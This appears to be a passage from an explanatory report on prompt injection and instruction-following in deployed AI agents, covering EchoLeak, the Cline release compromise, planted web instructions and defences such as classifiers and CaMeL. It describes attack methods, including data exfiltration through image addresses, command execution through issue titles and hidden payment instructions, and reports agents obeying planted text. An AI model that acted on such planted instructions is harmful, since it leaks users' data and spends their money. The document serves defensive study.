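Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that written instructions can lose their effect too. Its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) contains the English system prompt for that model. The version of 24 November 2025 states that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and that a set of reminders may therefore appear at the end of the user's message. The version of 18 January 2026 no longer mentions forgetting and says only that the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions.

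A reminder in that position is close to the model's next reply, where repeated rules worked well in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues. But it also puts the company's words inside the user's message, where a user can imitate them. In the system prompt, Anthropic warns Claude about this, advises caution with tagged text in the user's message if it encourages Claude to act against its values, and says it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions. If the model follows this, a forged reminder can make Claude stricter but not more permissive. However, the warning is also an instruction in the prompt, so it could lose its effect in a long conversation along with the rules that the reminder is supposed to restore.

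Users objected to the reminders' effect on Claude's tone. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald quotes reminder text that users could read in the model's displayed reasoning. The text instructed Claude not to open with praise, to assess the user's ideas critically and to look out for signs of mania or psychosis. Fitzgerald argues that this turned a collaborator into a suspicious critic halfway through a conversation. One user he quotes said that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders.

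The complaints that Rivasseau cited came from users seeking companionship, but Fitzgerald's examples also include people doing theoretical work, so the side effects seem to have reached a wider group. A sudden change in tone could mean that the original instructions had faded and the reminder restored them. It could equally mean that the reminder gave a few rules more weight than they had at the start. Fitzgerald's article is a polemic with no count of affected users, and its examples don't show which explanation is right.

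Outsiders can't easily check which reminders are in use today. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of its core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that those pages don't include.

### Three attacks on deployed products

An early and widely shared case of direct injection involved a car dealership in Watsonville, California. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, instructed the chatbot on the dealership's website to agree with anything the customer proposed. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted and called the offer legally binding. The dealer's full instructions are not public, but they are very unlikely to have allowed this.

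The evidence is a set of screenshots that Bakke posted, and there is no report that he got the car. The case resembles a customer of the kitchen shop getting an assistant with a $50 limit to promise $120. The model could promise the car but could not hand it over, and the harm was mostly embarrassment.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an indirect attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it in June 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the software retrieved the email and placed it in the context with confidential material. The planted instructions got the model to put some of that material into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically,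 and the request carried the data out of the company.

The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The planted text worked alongside the employee's own question, so the answer could look normal. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers. Aim Labs showed that the attack was possible in a product companies were using, but there is no public evidence that a criminal carried it out.

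Harm did follow in the case of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers used a language model to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on GitHub, and their software inserted each report's title into the model's prompt. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published an account of how instructions in a title could get the model to run commands, which an attacker could use to reach the system that published new versions of Cline and steal its credentials.

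About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Developers and automated systems downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. According to Khan, someone else had found his test of the attack and used it. The release is well established, but outsiders know less about who was responsible, and the download count doesn't show how many people were affected.

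The prompt injection was only the first step in this attack. It caused serious trouble because a model that read messages from strangers could also run commands on a system connected to the release process.

### Planted instructions on live websites

Security companies have looked for planted text on the open web to find out how common such attacks are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples from live sites that Forcepoint published in April 2026. One forbade AI systems to answer questions about the page, supposedly on behalf of the copyright owner. Another told them to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. More dangerous examples were meant to make an agent delete files, reveal a secret key or send $5,000 through PayPal.

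Mayur Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, concluded from the PayPal example's exact amount and detailed steps that its author meant it for immediate use. Those details suggest an intention to steal, but they don't show that the text would work on a current model. The example that asks for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the term used in hacking competitions for the hidden text that players must find, so it may come from an exercise rather than a crime.

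The article doesn't report any agent following any of the ten texts, or give the number of pages Forcepoint searched. That number matters because ten examples in ten thousand pages would suggest a more common and more serious problem than ten in a billion. Sewani also points out that the danger depends on what the agent can do, since a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is a low risk.

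*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their sites. They hid instructions by moving text off the visible page or putting it in machine-readable metadata. One site imitated the documentation of a Python library and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and claimed to be the authoritative version.

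The fake licence presents a payment as a necessary step in the user's own task, a technique that Nasr and colleagues found to be common in their attacks on defences. Zscaler tested the sites in a sandbox with its own agent running on 26 models, and four of the models (15%) made the payment. The share of agents in use that would pay may differ, because some models have far more users than others. It would also depend on how many agents can spend money without asking.

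GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, every model judged the fake correctly. The failure is more like falling for ordinary fraud than ranking instructions incorrectly, since a person who had never heard of DeBank might make the same mistake. Better training on the instruction hierarchy wouldn't necessarily help a model that lacks information about which site is real.

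The table separates the existence of hostile text from its effects.

| Case | Hostile text | Did a model act on it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealership, 2023 | Written by a customer | Yes, according to his screenshots | No report of a sale |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Written by researchers | Yes, in their demonstration | None, according to Microsoft |
| Cline, 2026 | In a problem report, by Khan's account | Yes, by the same account | Unauthorised release, about 4,000 downloads |
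| Forcepoint, 2026 | Ten texts on live sites | No report | No report |
| Zscaler, 2026 | Two campaigns on live sites | Four of 26 models paid, in a sandbox | No report of a victim |

The web findings show that people are trying to exploit agents. They are much weaker evidence that these attempts succeed, and they do not show how much money or data anyone has lost. The absence of known victims is only slightly reassuring, because a user might not notice a $3 payment and a company might not notice an EchoLeak-style leak.

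### How much weight case reports can bear

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory. EchoLeak showed that data could be stolen through an email that nobody opened. In the Cline incident, an attack spread from one project to the computers of people who had never used the project's automated sorting system.

A single case can't establish how often the failure happens. Nobody has published the number of OpenClaw sessions in which a user asked the agent to wait for approval and it did. Yue's experience could have happened whether agents broke such rules in one session in a hundred or one in a million, and these rates would call for very different precautions.

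The record also overrepresents incidents that get publicity. Ahmed reports that Yue's post had almost 10 million views by early March. An unknown user who lost the same emails would probably have had far fewer. Some failures go unreported because users can't detect them. If the shop's assistant stopped following a rule about tone after a long conversation, the customer would have no reason to complain, because she never knew about the rule.

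In most cases, the account comes from a single interested party. Yue wrote the instruction, described the failure and proposed the explanation. Microsoft and OpenAI assess their own products, while Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against the threats they find. These reports may still be accurate, but independent checks are rare. Repeated reports of an incident can also be mistaken for confirmation. The AI Incident Database entry on Yue's case links to a single press article about what she said, and the OECD entry describes the same event, so adding up the entries in the two databases would count it twice.

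Companies that run these systems hold much better evidence. They could use their records to find the exact text a model received before it broke a rule, and to count the other sessions in which it followed the same rule. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by estimating sensitive conversations as shares of all users and messages, but the posts don't include how often its safeguards fail in ordinary long conversations.

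## Tests of defences outside the prompt

Hierarchy training, reminders and self-checks all depend on how a model responds to text, and an attacker can keep looking for text that defeats them. Developers can also add safeguards outside the model, using classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs and ordinary code to limit what it can do. The code-based approach draws on databases, where engineers solved a similar problem years ago.

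### Why the database remedy does not carry over

A shop's website may look up an order by sending the database a command that includes whatever the customer typed into a search box. If the program pastes that text straight into the command, a customer can type something that the database treats as a further command. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command with a blank for the customer's text. The database works out the structure of the command first and then treats the text only as a value, so the text can't change what the command does.

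A language model has no such separation, so David C argued in December 2025 that developers should treat it as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Engineers can fix an ordinary one, but he thinks a language model will always be confusable. If so, developers can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and they may have to avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He says SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on unprotected databases, and warns that AI applications could bring a similar wave of breaches.

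The best reply is that this is true of the model but not of the whole system. A parameterised query keeps text away from the component that interprets commands, so the database doesn't have to detect malicious text. Developers can similarly keep untrusted text away from whatever chooses an agent's actions. David C himself recommends research of this kind, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. But an assistant has to interpret a complaint to answer it, while a database only has to store it, so a misleading complaint can still distort the assistant's answer.

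OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks later, takes a similar view of the risk, comparing prompt injection to online scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company's main response is to find attacks before outsiders do. It used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker can test a draft attack in a simulator, study the agent's private reasoning and revise. In one case, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against such attacks. This makes them harder and more expensive, but the company acknowledges that it does not guarantee protection.

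### Classifiers for jailbreaks

A classifier used as a defence is a separate model that checks the user's message, the material from tools or the reply, and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. An attacker then has to get past both the classifier and the language model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that the classifiers it built against jailbreaks raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version that needs less computation. A probe scores every exchange, and only exchanges above a threshold go to a larger external classifier. This system had a 43% lower rate of newly discovered high-risk vulnerabilities than a single classifier that needed about 40 times as much computation, but it refused slightly more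 real queries (0.050% compared with 0.038%).

The paper gives the new system's computing overhead as 3.5% of that of the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added the 23.7% reported in 2025, the new one adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the rate of false alarms should be lower.

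### Classifiers for planted instructions

These results don't carry over to prompt injection. A jailbreak classifier checks for content that is dangerous whoever asks for it, such as instructions for a weapon, but a planted instruction can be harmless in itself. "Send the replacement to this address" is a normal request from the shop's customer but an attack if it appears in the courier's note, so a classifier would have to determine whether the source of a request is entitled to make it.

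*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the standard test for this kind of attack. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code judges the results, because the planted text might also fool a language model used as the judge. The code inspects the emails, payments and bookings to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a second model to detect attacks reduced this to 8%.

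But AgentDojo makes filters look better than they are. Its documents and web pages rarely contain legitimate instructions, so a filter that removes every instruction it finds interferes little with the agent's tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 longer tasks in which the agent needs at least one instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks with no defence and no attack. It completed none with Protect AI's filter and 10% with another filter, PIGuard.

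With a third filter, PromptGuard2, GPT-4o completed 60% of the tasks when there was no attack, but only 21% under attack. If the filter detects an injection, it discards the tool's entire output, including information that the agent needs. Attacks still succeeded in 27% of cases, compared with 38% without a defence. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers succeeded much more often against filters of this kind.

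### The refund limit in ordinary code

The shop's assistant can't pay anyone by itself. It writes a request to refund a certain amount on a certain order, and the shop's software approves or rejects it. To enforce the $50 limit, the software should add up all refunds on the order, because three refunds of $40 would each fall under the limit but together return the full price of the $120 kettle. It should also confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and send the money only to the card that paid for it.

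With these checks in place, the shop can't lose more than $50 per order through the refund tool, whatever the customer or the courier writes and whatever the model has lost from its context. This limit holds only if the code is correct, and the shop could still lose money if the assistant has another way to give it away, such as a tool that issues discount codes. The checks also don't ensure that a refund is deserved. Someone who convinced the assistant that 200 orders had arrived broken could collect $50 on each, so the shop would also want a daily limit.

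Security agencies call the general principle least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. David C passes on a stricter version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Couriers can't issue refunds, so an assistant that had read a courier's note would lose the refund tool. This would stop the attack but also ordinary refunds, because the note comes with the order record the assistant has to check. The shop could solve this by having the lookup tool return only the price and delivery date.

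### Confirmation by a person

The software can ask a person to approve actions that are sometimes right and sometimes harmful. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval before a model sends emails outside the organisation, changes access permissions or runs scripts. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before they complete a purchase or send an email.

A confirmation is more reliable when the cancellation service enforces it, because a model told to ask first can fail to follow that instruction. If the service does nothing until the customer presses a button, the model can't cancel her order without her, even if a summary has dropped her request to be asked first. The button should show the order number and amount taken from the request itself, since planted text may have influenced the model's description of it.

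There is less evidence on how well people do this. OpenAI advises users to check each request carefully but gives no figure for how often they catch a harmful one. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests in a day may not read the next one closely. Confirmations also slow an agent down. In AgentDyn, agents stopped to ask so often that Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without confirmation. The benchmark's attack success rates were therefore measured without a protection that many products have.

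### CaMeL on one email task

Fixed limits don't prevent an attacker from misusing actions that the agent is allowed to take. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, is designed so that untrusted text can't determine which actions the agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the two language models it uses. A privileged model plans the work without seeing any untrusted text, and a quarantined model processes that text without access to privileged tools.

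Suppose a manager at the shop asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to Julie. The privileged model receives this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program. In simplified form, it might be:

```
notes = find_file("Monday meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this text", notes)
send_email(to="julie@shop.example", body=summary)
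```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes, stores them without showing them to the privileged model, and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns a summary. Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send the customer list to an outside address. The quarantined model might follow it, but it has no email tool and the program has no line that fetches the customer list, so the most the planted text can do here is corrupt the summary.

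Before the last line runs, the interpreter also checks it against the developer's policy, using a record of where each value came from and who may see it. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it. This check matters most when an argument comes from untrusted text. If the manager had asked the agent to email "whoever is named in the notes", an attacker could have changed the name. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address and an altered file name as examples of what these policies can block.

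The program works like a parameterised query. The privileged model fixes the program's structure before any untrusted text arrives, and that text can only fill in values. A policy must then specify which values are acceptable, so someone has to decide in advance who may receive what.

### Security and utility on AgentDojo

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares three systems on AgentDojo, including its own, also called SecureClaw. Another, Progent, generates a least-privilege policy from the user's request and enforces it on later tool calls, as *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) explains.

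| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 | 337 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 | 356 of 629 |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 195 of 629 |

A count of zero against prepared attacks would be weak evidence by itself, as the twelve broken defences showed. CaMeL's result deserves more trust because no wording in a document can add a line to a program that already exists. The utility figure is less certain. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but CaMeL completed only 30% of the tasks in this comparison. The developers of a competing system ran the comparison, using an adapted copy of CaMeL.

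The setup can also affect CaMeL's utility. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle that output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool, as the original developers had done. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

A more basic problem is that an agent can't plan some tasks in advance. For example, it may discover only at the checkout that it needs a code from the user's email. Li and colleagues found that just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes, whereas all of their own tasks do. The table shows their results with GPT-4o.

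| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tool Filter selects the tools the task needs at the start and removes the others, including some that turn out to be necessary later. Progent can update its policy as it goes, but it had difficulty granting the right permissions when there were many tools, and the mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT also sets constraints at the start, but it removes instructions it finds in retrieved content and checks each later action, which preserved about half of the agent's utility.

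CaMeL's perfect security score here means little, because it never completed a task. The benchmark is an extreme test, since every task was written to defeat advance planning, and nobody knows what share of real requests are like this. Hao Li also led the development of DRIFT, so others need to confirm its relative success, although PIGuard, another defence from his group, did badly on the same benchmark. The attacks were generic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are weak against the newest models. The results are therefore better evidence about lost utility than about security.

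### Several agents and graphical interfaces

Companies increasingly use systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. The first agent may treat a document as untrusted and then include part of it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the request as coming from its user, so text planted in the document reaches the model that plans its actions. The researchers prove that in any such hierarchy where a tool returns untrusted text, some user request will allow this, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass on one another's results.

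Their remedy gives each request between agents two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving planner. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and none with the new protocol. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the researchers suggest that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to test the best models.

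Stronger models lost less utility. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate protection lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The new protocol lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Better models write plans that anticipate more possibilities, so the loss may continue to shrink, but no plan can cover an unforeseeable step.

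An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking is harder to protect, because it normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program with branches for everything it expected to encounter, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. These programs averaged 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps never ran. The protected agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. The evaluation counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the success rate on the first attempt may be lower.

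These agents also have a weakness that CaMeL's basic design doesn't address. Planted material can't add a step, but it can mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen and steer the program into a branch that suits the attacker. Policies help little, because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning that code could check. Foerster and colleagues tried two safeguards, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but found ways around both. Peters-Gill and colleagues also report that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't track every way one value can depend on another, so the software can fall short of the design's theoretical guarantee.

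### What code can and cannot enforce

Code can enforce a rule if a violation shows up in a value it can compare, such as an amount, an address or a tool name. This test divides the shop's rules as follows.

| Rule | What code can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than $50 | The payment service rejects anything higher | Whether the customer should get a refund |
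| Send order details only to the customer | The email service accepts only the address on the account | What the email says |
| Don't cancel without asking | Nothing happens until the customer presses a button | Explaining the choice clearly |
| Never promise more than $50 | The software writes the official refund offer | Promises made elsewhere in the reply |
| Be polite and answer the question | Nothing | The whole rule |

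The rule about promises is a mixed case. The shop could have its software state the refund, using the amount the payment service has approved, and tell customers that only this statement counts. A customer could still talk the assistant into promising more, but she would have less reason to rely on that promise.

Code cannot check rules about tone, relevance or judgement by comparing a value with a limit. A second model could grade each reply for politeness, but it would also make mistakes, as the classifiers do. For these rules the developer still depends on the prompt or on training, and has to accept that some replies will break them.

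Prompts also make the stricter designs usable. Foerster and colleagues wrote general routines for cookie banners and failed clicks into the planner's system prompt, and they note that improving this prompt can raise utility without weakening the security guarantee. If the planner overlooks part of the prompt, the agent may fail at its task, but a malicious web page still can't add an action to its program.
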